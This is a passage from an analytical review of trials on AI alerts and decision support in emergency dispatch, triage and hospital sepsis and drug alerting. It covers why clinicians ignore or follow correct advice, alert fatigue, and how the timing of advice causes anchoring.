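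| Median time to sending an ambulance | 88 seconds | 110 seconds |

Nobody randomised the dispatchers, so other changes over the same period may explain part of the 14-point rise in compressions. Ambulances also left 22 seconds later. Still, the rise is much larger than the 3-point difference in CPR instructions in the Copenhagen trial, and it followed better questions, instructions and training, with no predictive model. Byrsell also estimated the effect of meeting the American Heart Association's faster targets: 25 more patients would have survived if dispatchers had recognised every arrest within 60 seconds, and 73 more if compressions had started within 90 seconds.

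The Copenhagen trial did not compare survival. The closest measure, in the article's list of patient characteristics, is whether the patient's heart started beating again. It did in 31.8 percent of arrests with the alert shown and 28.9 percent with it hidden, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial's registration, copied on the clinical trials website Syfrah, also listed the use of public defibrillators and the dispatch of volunteer responders among its aims, but the published results cover neither. Sending more help does not always improve survival. In HeartRunner, a randomised trial, sending volunteers did not improve 30-day survival, the European Society of Cardiology reported in August (ESC, 2026).

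### The Swedish ranking trial

The other trial, known as MADLAD, tested a different kind of advice, for moments when more patients needed an ambulance than there were ambulances available (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*). It ran from February 2021 to December 2024 in Uppsala and later also in Västmanland, regions that together have about half a million people and at most 32 ambulances.

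All the patients were adults whom a nurse had already judged to need an ambulance but not lights and sirens. When one became free, the trial worked like this:

1. The ambulance dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button.
2. The server calculated a risk score for each patient and chose at random whether to reveal the result.
3. If it revealed the result, a mark appeared next to the patient with the highest score, in red if the model was confident and orange if it wasn't.
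4. The dispatcher talked to the nurses who had assessed the patients, and then sent the ambulance to the patient they thought needed it most.

The model worked from the nurses' recorded answers and typed notes. It estimated four things: whether the crew would find something wrong on their first assessment, whether they would drive to hospital with lights and sirens, whether they would give treatment on the way, and whether the patient would be admitted within 72 hours or die within 30 days. The first counted for half of the score and the second for a quarter.

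Spangler and colleagues judged the choices by the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which rates how ill a patient is from vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and temperature. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, or one tied for highest. The model had not been trained on NEWS, so it had no built-in advantage over the staff.

| Who chose | Correct choices |
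|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 55.7% |
| Staff without the mark | 62.5% |
| Staff with the mark | 68.3% |
| The model alone, in the same situations as the staff with the mark | 72.2% |

Random choice did so well because most situations involved only two patients and ties counted as correct. Staff beat it by 6.8 percentage points on their own and by 12.6 with the mark, so the advice nearly doubled their margin over chance. This amounts to about one more correct choice in every 17 situations.

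This result is fragile. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63 and a P value of .047. Spangler and colleagues had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 because the results were needed for a doctoral thesis. They filled in patients' missing vital signs using a statistical method that involves random draws, and they report that changing the starting point of those draws can change whether the main result is statistically significant.

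The groups also came out uneven, with 660 situations in the group that saw the mark and 585 in the other. Spangler and colleagues dropped 350 situations in which the dispatcher had run a new comparison before sending an ambulance to any of the patients, and 200 of these were first assigned to the group without the mark. They suspect that some dispatchers pressed the button again when they got no mark. If so, it slightly weakens the trial, but it also means that these dispatchers wanted the advice. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high.

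On a second measure, which used the outcomes the model was trained to predict, staff chose the sicker patient in 69.6 percent of situations with the mark and 63.0 percent without it. This is weak confirmation, because it comes from most of the same patients. A real but modest gain seems most likely, though a repeat trial could plausibly find a gain of 2 points or of 10.

### Whether staff could tell good advice from bad

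The Swedish trial is the better test of the third premise, because it recorded every choice whether or not the advice was right. Without the mark, staff sent the ambulance to the model's preferred patient 54.0 percent of the time, because their own judgement agreed with it. With the mark, the figure rose to 80.9 percent. The advice changed the decision in roughly 27 of every 100 situations, for a net gain of about 6 correct choices. Many of the other changes either replaced a correct choice with a wrong one or made no difference because the patients tied.

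Staff overrode the mark in about 126 situations. If they had always followed it, they would have made about 26 more correct choices. This is an after-the-fact estimate, but it suggests that the overrides made decisions worse overall.

The red and orange marks for the model's confidence showed when its advice was more reliable, but staff didn't use this information. When the model was confident, its preferred patient was the sickest, or tied for sickest, in 78.5 percent of situations, compared with 67.4 percent when it wasn't. Staff followed confident advice 81.7 percent of the time and unconfident advice 80.3 percent of the time.

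Spangler and colleagues also estimated that staff would have been right in 71.8 percent of situations, almost as often as the model alone, if they had kept their own choices when the model's confidence was low and followed it when its confidence was high. These percentages imply that staff and the model were each right roughly 67 percent of the time when the model's confidence was low. When its confidence was high, staff were right about 70 percent of the time and could have reached 78.5 percent by following it, so nearly all the loss came from overriding high-confidence advice.

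Some of those overrides may have been good decisions that look like errors when measured by NEWS. An old man with a broken hip may be in terrible pain and still have normal vital signs, and a nurse who has spoken to him may reasonably send the ambulance to him first. The model tended to give higher priority to patients with breathing trouble, fever or general decline in old age, and the first two show up directly in vital signs. Spangler and colleagues accept that NEWS may be an imperfect measure of patients' need for an ambulance.

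Staff followed the advice about as often at the end of the trial as at the beginning. The odds that they followed it fell by an estimated 2 percent a month, which could be chance (P = .07). If the fall is real, it would reduce the odds by about 60 percent over the nearly four years, so a centre that adopts such a tool should keep measuring how often staff follow its advice.

### Why the Swedish result may not carry over to a live call

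The staff in Sweden had time to confer. The calls were over, the nurses had written their notes, and the patients who got the first ambulance had typically waited about half an hour for it, so an extra minute of discussion made little difference. A dispatcher listening to a wife describe her husband's "snoring" can't stop to discuss an alert with colleagues. The mark even seems to have shortened the discussion, since the median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with it and 202 seconds without. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

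The two trials had similar room for improvement. Always following the advice would have gained 9.5 points in Copenhagen, counting only real arrests, and 9.7 in Sweden. Copenhagen's dispatchers got about a quarter of the possible gain and the Swedish staff about 60 percent. Time was not the only difference between the trials. The Swedish staff asked for the advice by pressing a button, and they had to send the ambulance to somebody, so following the advice didn't use up an extra crew. The trials differ in all these ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. A trial that gave one group of Copenhagen dispatchers training and feedback on the alert, and another group only the alert, would test at least one explanation.

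Model accuracy doesn't seem to explain the difference between the Swedish and Copenhagen results. The Swedish model was mediocre by the usual measures, with a C-index (equivalent to AUROC here) between 0.58 and 0.75 across the outcomes it predicted. But a mediocre model can help people who do only a little better than chance without it, and the Copenhagen dispatchers were already recognising nine in ten of the arrests that their model flagged.

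Newer language models can attempt the same ranking without special training. In a simulation that Lee and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, agreed with paramedics on 76.5 percent of decisions about which request should come first. Agreement rose to 93.8 percent when the paramedics were unanimous, but those were presumably the easiest decisions, on which staff need advice least.

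### Suggested questions in telephone triage

Advice can also improve a call by prompting a better question. In *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation*, Fotland (2026) tested this with 22 nurses at five Norwegian out-of-hours centres. The centres handle everything from minor complaints to emergencies, and calls average about five minutes.

The prototype showed the nurse eight suggested questions, which changed as the call went on. One was meant to catch highly urgent cases, three followed up topics already raised, three came from similar calls and one was a common question. The nurse clicked to confirm or deny each symptom, and the software turned the answers into notes. The nurses handled 15 invented cases, played by trained callers, in October 2022 without the prototype and again in March 2023 with it. One researcher rated the 320 pairs of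 recordings without knowing which round each recording came from.

The rating for medical quality rose from 6.83 to 7.16 out of 10, a small but statistically significant gain. Communication, patient safety and call length did not change significantly. The share of calls in which nurses chose the right level of urgency rose from 69 to 75 percent, which was not a significant change either. The most valuable result in the study, if it is real, is that the number of patients rated as not urgent enough fell from 49 to 30. The number rated as too urgent went from 49 to 50.

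The design can't show that the software improved the nurses' decisions. There was no comparison group, and the nurses had five more months of experience and had seen all 15 cases before. Fotland's team had also trained the software on the same 15 cases, to see how a well-performing system would affect the nurses. Real calls would be much harder for the software.

The nurses did worse at collecting the patient's location, one of the clearest changes in the study (P < .001). They were also less likely to check that callers understood the advice. The prototype had boxes for age and sex but no question or field for location, and the nurses seem to have concentrated on what was on the screen. An out-of-hours nurse can often call back to get a missing location, but an emergency dispatcher whose line drops may not know where to send the ambulance. Any tool that suggests questions to dispatchers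 should keep the address field at the top of the screen until somebody has filled it in.

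## Why dispatchers and clinicians ignore correct alerts

Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests while a correct alert was on their screens. Ignoring some of those alerts may have been reasonable, because about four in five alerts in the trial were false and a dispatcher can't know during the call which are correct. So although the missed arrests look like under-use, which means relying on AI advice less than its accuracy warrants, some may not be. Hospitals have far more experience of this problem, because their software has interrupted doctors and nurses for decades, first with warnings about drugs and later about sepsis.

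### Five reasons for ignoring an alert

People ignore alerts for at least five reasons, and each needs a different remedy. A dispatch centre should find out which one applies before it retrains staff.

| Reason | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Such alerts are usually false | Most turn out wrong, and staff respond more when the share of true ones rises |
| The alert repeats what the user knows | Users can name the problem before they see the alert, or have already begun treating it |
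| It comes too late | Time stamps show that the decision usually precedes the alert |
| It names no action | Users acknowledge it and do nothing more, but do act when the same alert comes with an instruction |
| The user can't see its grounds | Users who see the reasons follow correct alerts more often than users who see only the alert |

A hospital can use its own records to check whether alerts were accurate, whether they came in time, and whether staff already knew the information. To learn whether adding an instruction or a reason to an alert would help, it has to run an experiment, and few hospitals have done so.

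Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts after they have received many that were false or told them nothing new. A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, since users may have had good reasons to override most alerts from the first day. To show fatigue, researchers have to compare how people respond to equally accurate alerts after receiving few alerts and after receiving many.

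Some alerts fail in several ways at once. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted nurses to request a suicide assessment. It appeared after the nurse had completed an assessment, it relied on old entries such as depression in the patient's problem list instead of the reason for the current admission, and it gave the nurse no way to act from the alert.

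### Drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about possible harmful drug interactions and recorded allergies. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of the 101,492 allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital in 2023.

Most of those overrides were probably right. In 70 percent of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52 percent they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Only about one alert in ten was for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. If each alert took ten seconds, prescribers spent about 280 hours on alerts that year, or roughly 16 minutes for each of the 1,074 they accepted.

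Habit also seems to play a part. Prescribers overrode 98.5 percent of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, only slightly fewer than when it was mild. Doctors at the hospital told Masud and colleagues that they could often predict an alert and would pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default.

Override rates elsewhere are lower but still high. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, gives average override rates from 46 to 96 percent. Experts who examined the overrides afterwards judged 29 to 100 percent of them appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often at primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals. Reviewers judged 68 percent appropriate. The rest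 put patients at risk of harm such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure, even though the practices had already screened out the least important alerts. Nearly a third is a lot of inappropriate overrides, though the sample covers only the heaviest overriders.

A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on it by stopping one of the drugs or booking a heart tracing later, as *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts. In a third of the overrides they said they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27 percent that they would adjust the dose. If they did, the alerts worked more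 often than the override rate suggests. But the Alabama doctors' habit of picking meaningless reasons shows that stated reasons can be unreliable, so a hospital would have to check whether the monitoring happened.

At one hospital, doctors had to phone a pharmacist for a password before they could override a drug interaction warning. They still overrode 65 percent of the warnings, according to *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. They had already heard the pharmacist's reasons, so a lack of explanation can't account for those overrides. The article also cites research in which doctors already knew about 82 percent of the interactions that the software flagged.

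The clearest evidence that prior knowledge matters comes from alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to clear the drugs. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 such alerts. Doctors overrode 60 percent of the alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before. The counts imply that they overrode only 37 of the other 949, or 4 percent. The warning was the same in both cases, but a doctor whose patient has already taken ibuprofen without trouble has a reason to discount it. Emergency doctors accepted 72 of their 75 alerts, so haste doesn't always lead people to dismiss a warning.

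### A sepsis model that failed outside checks

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and patients who get antibiotics early are more likely to survive. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model flagged 6,971 patients but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent. Only 843 of the flagged patients, or 12 percent, had sepsis, and doctors had already given most of them timely antibiotics. The other 183 had not been treated in time, so the alert might have changed treatment for about one flagged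 patient in 38.

The alerts may also have often come late. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites an analysis in which the model's success rate fell from 87 percent to 63 percent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from data that doctors create once they already suspect sepsis.

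*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that random alerts would have matched the original model's specificity in two county emergency departments. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Mirugwe reports that by 2023, staff at one large health system were acknowledging only 13 percent of Epic's sepsis alerts.

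Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found it better than the first version at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old model. The new version flagged true cases a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians took any step that suggested they had recognised sepsis, early enough to be useful.

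The number of alerts is still a problem because the model rescores every patient every 15 minutes. Staff would deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces their number but doesn't make the rest more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that 14.5 percent of flagged patients had sepsis but only about 4 percent of individual alerts were correct. Nurses deal with individual alerts, so a per-patient figure can make a system look three or four times as reliable as it seems to them. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

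### Sepsis alerts followed by earlier treatment

An alert can be useful even when its accuracy is poor. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, tested Epic's sepsis score in a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients who had sepsis. In the alert group, the software put an early warning flag in the patient's record and notified a pharmacist. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. Yasir Tarabichi, who worked on the trial, told Case Western Reserve University that earlier studies had judged the score in isolation, whereas his team had designed it to support the staff's response. This trial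 is the best evidence that delivery matters, because the score had done badly elsewhere.

The same review describes a cluster-randomised trial at a Thai hospital, where a machine learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent. The median time was already 50 minutes without the alert, which left little delay to remove, and it fell only to 46. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports another trial, which found no effect from an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis. Sites switched the alert on in random order, and 39.0 percent of patients reached the treatment goal with it, compared with 38.9 percent without it.

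The largest trial is SCREEN, which covered 60,055 ward patients at five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. Its software used a simple rule, rather than a trained model, to raise an alert when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or a change in mental state. The rule ran silently on every ward at first, and the hospitals then made the alerts visible on a few wards at a time, in random order. Of the patients on wards with visible alerts, 3.2 percent died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1 percent of patients on wards without them, according to Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises intensive care trials. After the researchers adjusted for ward and time period, the risk of death was 15 percent lower with the alerts (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 23 percent).

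The results needed some adjustment because wards with visible alerts came later in the trial and the pandemic began partway through. Of the patients in the alert group, 11.8 percent had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2 percent of the others. But the entire benefit depends on the adjustment, and the size of that benefit is hard to believe. The reported gain of one life for every 206 patients screened implies about 143 fewer deaths. Judging by the raw rates, the alerts led to fluids within 12 hours for about 330 more patients and new antibiotics for about 370 more. Unless the alerts also improved care in ways that nobody measured, this extra treatment would have had to prevent one death for every two or three patients who received it. Sensible Medicine also criticised the published article for never discussing how small the absolute difference was.

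SCREEN also found signs of harm. Emergency resuscitation calls rose from 0.6 to 1.0 percent of patients, new dialysis from 3.6 to 4.5 percent, and *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can trigger, from 0.5 to 0.6 percent. The alert may have saved some lives, but the trial is weaker evidence for that than its main result suggests.

TREWS, a sepsis alert system developed at Johns Hopkins, has impressive results, but they don't come from a randomised trial. It flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals, and 8,033 of the flagged patients had sepsis. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) reports that clinicians entered an assessment for 89 percent of flagged patients, and did so within three hours for 73 percent. Patients whose doctor confirmed sepsis within three hours got their first antibiotic order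 1.85 hours sooner than those whose alerts doctors dismissed or never assessed. That comparison favours the alert, because a doctor who has just confirmed sepsis is about to order antibiotics anyway, unlike one who has dismissed the alert.

COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis, went live in two emergency departments at UC San Diego in late 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. Mortality fell by 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3 to 9.5 percent. The later rate was 1.9 points below what the paper's statistical model predicted without the alert, because that model forecast a rise in mortality. The improvement was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

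*Digital innovation in healthcare* used the records of 718,000 patients in England to study hospital groups that introduced sepsis screening tools. Mortality fell everywhere, but much of the fall continued an existing trend. After adjustment for that trend, the reduction was significant in two of the three groups with a screening tool.

### AI triage support in emergency departments

Triage nurses sort patients by urgency much as dispatchers do, though they can see the patient. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared three triage methods at a very busy state hospital in Istanbul, with 6,000 adults allocated to each. Nurses used two standard methods, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System, and Infermedica, an AI system that turns symptoms and medical history into a risk score and a suggested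 category.

Complications occurred in 4.4 percent of Infermedica patients and 10.3 percent of Manchester patients. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 0.39 times as high with Infermedica as with Manchester (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). These differences are too large to take at face value. A confidence interval that narrow requires about 500 deaths among the 12,000 patients in the two groups, or one in 24, which is a high rate given that Boğa excluded everyone who arrived with unstable vital signs. He also excluded patients whom the hospital later transferred or who came back during the study. Those exclusions depended on events after triage, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. Boğa says the study can't firmly establish cause.

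In 2025, Mount Sinai in New York compared a model's forecasts of who would need admission with those of more than 500 nurses, across seven hospitals and nearly 50,000 visits. Adding the nurses' forecasts to the model's didn't significantly improve accuracy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. The study didn't test whether nurses would decide better if they saw the model's forecasts. A hospital could use such forecasts to plan beds without showing them to nurses, which would avoid the problem of ignored alerts.

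Few studies measure what triage staff do with AI advice. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (2025) searched five years of research and found only six studies that met its criteria. Machine learning reduced wrong triage decisions by 0.3 to 8.9 percent in those studies. Most were single-centre studies, and there was too little data on whether clinicians accepted the advice. Commercial interests are also common in this field. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the economics of TriageGO at several American sites, and three of its eight authors work for Danaher, which sells the tool.

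### What set the more successful alerts apart

Who receives an alert seems to affect whether it gets a response. COMPOSER sent its alerts to nurses because they open patients' charts often. An emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and would see an alert only on opening the right chart. Each nurse got an average of 1.65 alerts a month and dismissed only 5.9 percent without giving a response. In over half of all cases, the nurse chose "Will Notify MD Immediately". According to the trial protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, SCREEN sent its alert to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and the doctor had to acknowledge it. Nurses acknowledged it for 73 percent of patients with an alert and doctors for 72 percent.

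Results also tended to be better when there was an agreed next step. MetroHealth brought in a pharmacist who could speed up the antibiotics. SCREEN's hospitals trained ward staff in the alerts, as NEJM Clinician notes, and built a sepsis assessment into the record software. At another hospital system, a high score on a model that predicts deterioration triggered a short meeting between nurse and doctor. Researchers compared patients just above the cut-off with patients just below it, who were almost equally ill. The meeting reduced the share who later needed a higher level of care by 10.4 percentage points, according to the review of causal studies that also covered the septic shock trial. Even with a set procedure, though, staff may acknowledge an alert without acting on it. Only 14 percent of SCREEN's alerted patients had the recommended lactate blood test within 12 hours.

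Accuracy probably explains only part of whether clinicians respond to alerts. Only about 25 percent of the patients TREWS flagged had sepsis, yet clinicians assessed 89 percent of the patients it flagged. For Epic's first model at Michigan, 12 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, and the model flagged 18 percent of patients, compared with 7 percent for TREWS. The number of alerts seems to matter in itself, because Henry and colleagues found that clinicians were less likely to assess a TREWS alert promptly if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. High numbers of admissions had no such effect, which suggests alert fatigue more than general busyness. Clinicians who had recently dealt with an alert were 22 percent more likely to assess the next one in time.

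Clinicians also under-used TREWS alerts that they did read. They promptly assessed the alerts for 2,463 sepsis patients who went on to need a substantial course of antibiotics, and dismissed the alerts for 712 of them, or 29 percent. Dismissals were more common in the evening and at night, and when the patient lacked the usual symptoms, was younger, or was severely ill in ways that offered another explanation. Some dismissals may have been right at the time, if the sepsis developed later. But clinicians trusted alerts least when the signs weren't obvious, which is when an alert adds most. TREWS shows the reasons for its alerts, which may have helped, but nobody compared it with a version that didn't.

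No trial has varied an alert's recipient, next step and accuracy separately, so hospitals can't tell how much each contributes. The evaluators also differed, as researchers who had helped build TREWS and COMPOSER reported those successes, while outsiders did most of the testing of Epic's model. One of the lead researchers on TREWS is affiliated with a company that sells the technology.

### When ignoring an alert is sensible

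Acting on an alert is worthwhile when

p × benefit of acting on a true alert > (1 − p) × cost of acting on a false one

where p is the chance that the alert is true, given everything else the user knows.

Suppose a dispatcher thinks that a caller's father has fainted, and "possible cardiac arrest" appears on the screen. The relevant probability is how often the alert is right when the dispatcher disagrees with it, which was around one in 28 in Copenhagen's results. Overall, 18 percent of Copenhagen's alerts were true, but dispatchers recognise most of those arrests without help. Suppose also that catching a missed arrest saves one patient in 40, since many would die even with earlier compressions. The service then has to act on about 28 × 40 = 1,120 such alerts to save one life.

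If acting on an alert means sending the full cardiac arrest response, and each wasted journey ties up a crew for 45 minutes, saving that life takes 840 crew hours. At $300 an hour, that is about $250,000, which many health systems would pay if they had idle crews. But if other patients have to wait longer for an ambulance, some of them may die, and the dispatcher who ignores the alert could be making the better choice.

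A dispatcher could also act on the alert by asking one more question about the father's breathing. At ten seconds each, 1,120 questions take about three hours. Even if the answer revealed the arrest only half the time, dispatchers would spend about six hours per life saved. Ignoring the alert completely is then clearly a mistake, although 27 out of 28 such alerts are false.

Even when a dispatcher is right not to send an ambulance, they may still need to ask the caller another question. A centre that tells its dispatchers to send the full response whenever they accept an alert, as Copenhagen did, gives them a reason to reject alerts they should follow up with a question.

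An allergy warning is rarely worth checking if the patient took the drug safely last month. The chance that it is true is close to zero, and a doctor may see dozens of these warnings in a week, so even ten seconds on each is too much. Doctors who click past them are behaving sensibly, but the habit carries over to the rare warning about a life-threatening reaction. Hospitals can prevent that by switching off the useless warnings. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could safely switch off 52 to 70 percent of its allergy alerts.

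## Anchoring: how the moment of advice shapes the decision

A dispatcher may also ignore a correct alert because they made up their mind before it appeared. Anchoring is the influence of a first judgement or figure on later decisions, whoever supplied it. Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in 1974. People who have seen a starting figure, even an irrelevant one, usually adjust too little from it, because adjusting takes effort and they tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, cite research suggesting that stopping early can be a sensible way to give up some accuracy to save time. People in a hurry will presumably stop sooner.

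### What a dispatcher can anchor on

The caller's first words often anchor the dispatcher. For example, a son says, "My mum's having a panic attack." She is 61, sweating and short of breath, which could mean a heart attack, but the dispatcher starts by asking whether something has upset her.

The protocol can have the same effect. For example, a man may fall off a ladder because a stroke has weakened his left side. The dispatcher hears about the fall, opens the section on falls, and asks how far he fell and whether he is bleeding. That section determines the questions that follow, so even an open-minded dispatcher may never hear about the weakness, which would change the decision.

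Dispatchers also anchor on their own hunches. At one in the morning, a bouncer calls about a man slumped outside a club and slurring his words. The dispatcher has taken dozens of calls like this and thinks the man is drunk. When the bouncer adds that the man keeps dropping his phone from the same hand, the dispatcher takes it as another sign of drunkenness, though it could also be a sign of a stroke.

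In the last call, about a confused woman, the anchor comes from the AI, which displays "possible stroke" after half a minute. Her carer then mentions that she is diabetic and missed dinner. Low blood sugar can look like a stroke and is often easy to treat, but the dispatcher is already asking about her face and arms to check for stroke.

### How anchoring differs from overtrust

Overtrust means relying on AI advice more than its accuracy warrants. Three of the four calls involve no AI, so overtrust could not have occurred in them. Anchoring can also make people rely on AI advice too little. If a correct stroke alert had appeared during the bouncer's call, the dispatcher's hunch would have made the alert easier to dismiss.

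One way to tell overtrust from anchoring is to vary when the advice appears. A dispatcher who gives bad advice too much weight at 20 seconds and just as much at 80 seconds is overtrusting it. If the advice has less influence when it comes later, the difference is due to anchoring. Telling staff how often the AI is wrong may reduce overtrust, but it won't help a dispatcher who settled on a diagnosis before the AI gave any advice.

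Rastogi and colleagues express these biases mathematically. In a simplified form, with the odds of cardiac arrest as the judgement:

final odds = (first impression)^γ × (what the caller says next)^α × (AI advice)^β

Each exponent is a weight, and an unbiased person would have all three equal to 1. Suppose a caller says her father has fainted, and the dispatcher puts the odds of cardiac arrest at 1 to 20. She then describes slow, noisy breathing, which multiplies the odds by 4, and an alert multiplies them by 5. With unbiased weights, the odds are now 1 to 1, a 50 percent chance of arrest. If the dispatcher gives too much weight to the first impression, so that γ is 1.5, the chance is 18 percent. If the dispatcher instead gives the alert double weight, it is 83 percent.

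The model treats the caller's words and the AI advice as separate evidence. In dispatch they overlap because the software analyzes the same call, so the alert's multiplier here is much smaller than the 33 that applies to Copenhagen's alerts overall. Rastogi and colleagues call overweighting one's own prior belief "confirmation bias" and use "anchoring" only for overweighting the AI. For a dispatcher, it is more useful to ask whether their own judgment or the AI advice came first.

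### When the advice comes first

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether extra time weakens an anchor. They recruited 47 people online to predict whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences. After 15 practice questions, the participants answered 36 more with the AI's prediction already on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each.

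The researchers deliberately reversed a correct prediction in eight of the questions. Participants rejected these predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. Each extra second added about one percentage point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points, so the effect might be very small.

The researchers had also told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate, but only 58 percent of the predictions they saw were right. Some of the agreement therefore came from trust that the experiment had encouraged. No participants answered without the AI, so extra time might have helped simply because people could read the facts properly, whether or not they had an anchor.

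A second experiment, with 479 people, did include a group working alone. On questions where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, that group got 61.8 percent right. People who saw the AI's prediction and had about 18 seconds got 36.4 percent right. Those given 25 seconds for these questions, the same as the group working alone, got 37.5 percent right. Those who had 25 seconds and also saw a label saying the AI's confidence was low got 43.8 percent right.

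Wrong advice therefore caused a drop of about 25 points, and extra time alone recovered about one of them. This is hard to reconcile with the first experiment. Extra time seems to help only if people have a reason to use it to check the advice, and the label may have given them that reason.

### When the advice comes after a first answer

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had participants solve spatial puzzles and estimate counts. Participants saw the AI's suggestion only after giving a first answer. The researchers separately limited the time for the first answer and the time for reconsidering it.

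The effect of shortening the first period depended on the task. Participants who had longer to reconsider were more likely to follow the AI, though people generally kept their first answers.

Anchoring would explain why extra time had opposite effects in the two studies. It made people less likely to accept the AI's prediction in the first study, at least when the prediction was wrong, and more likely to accept it in the second. People in the first study started from the AI's prediction and people in the second started from their own answer, and in both cases extra time helped them move away from that starting point. The tasks were too different for this to be more than a plausible explanation.

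### Comparing the two orders

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested both orders on the same task in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Online participants played doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, they read a list of symptoms and a set of rules, then chose a medicine. The best medicine earned a full point, and a correct but weaker one earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a weaker one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent.

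In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half could see two timers, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien.

| | Average score | Seconds per alien | Accepted wrong or weaker advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, no AI | 0.66 | 86 | |
| No timers, advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No timers, advice after | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Timers, no AI | 0.51 | 44 | |
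| Timers, advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Timers, advice after | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

With the timers on, people who saw the advice first took 14 seconds less per alien than people who had to answer before seeing it, and scored about the same on each. In 20 minutes they could treat about 29 aliens and earn 22 points, while the other group could treat 22 and earn 17. This is a good argument for showing the advice first when patients are waiting in a queue.

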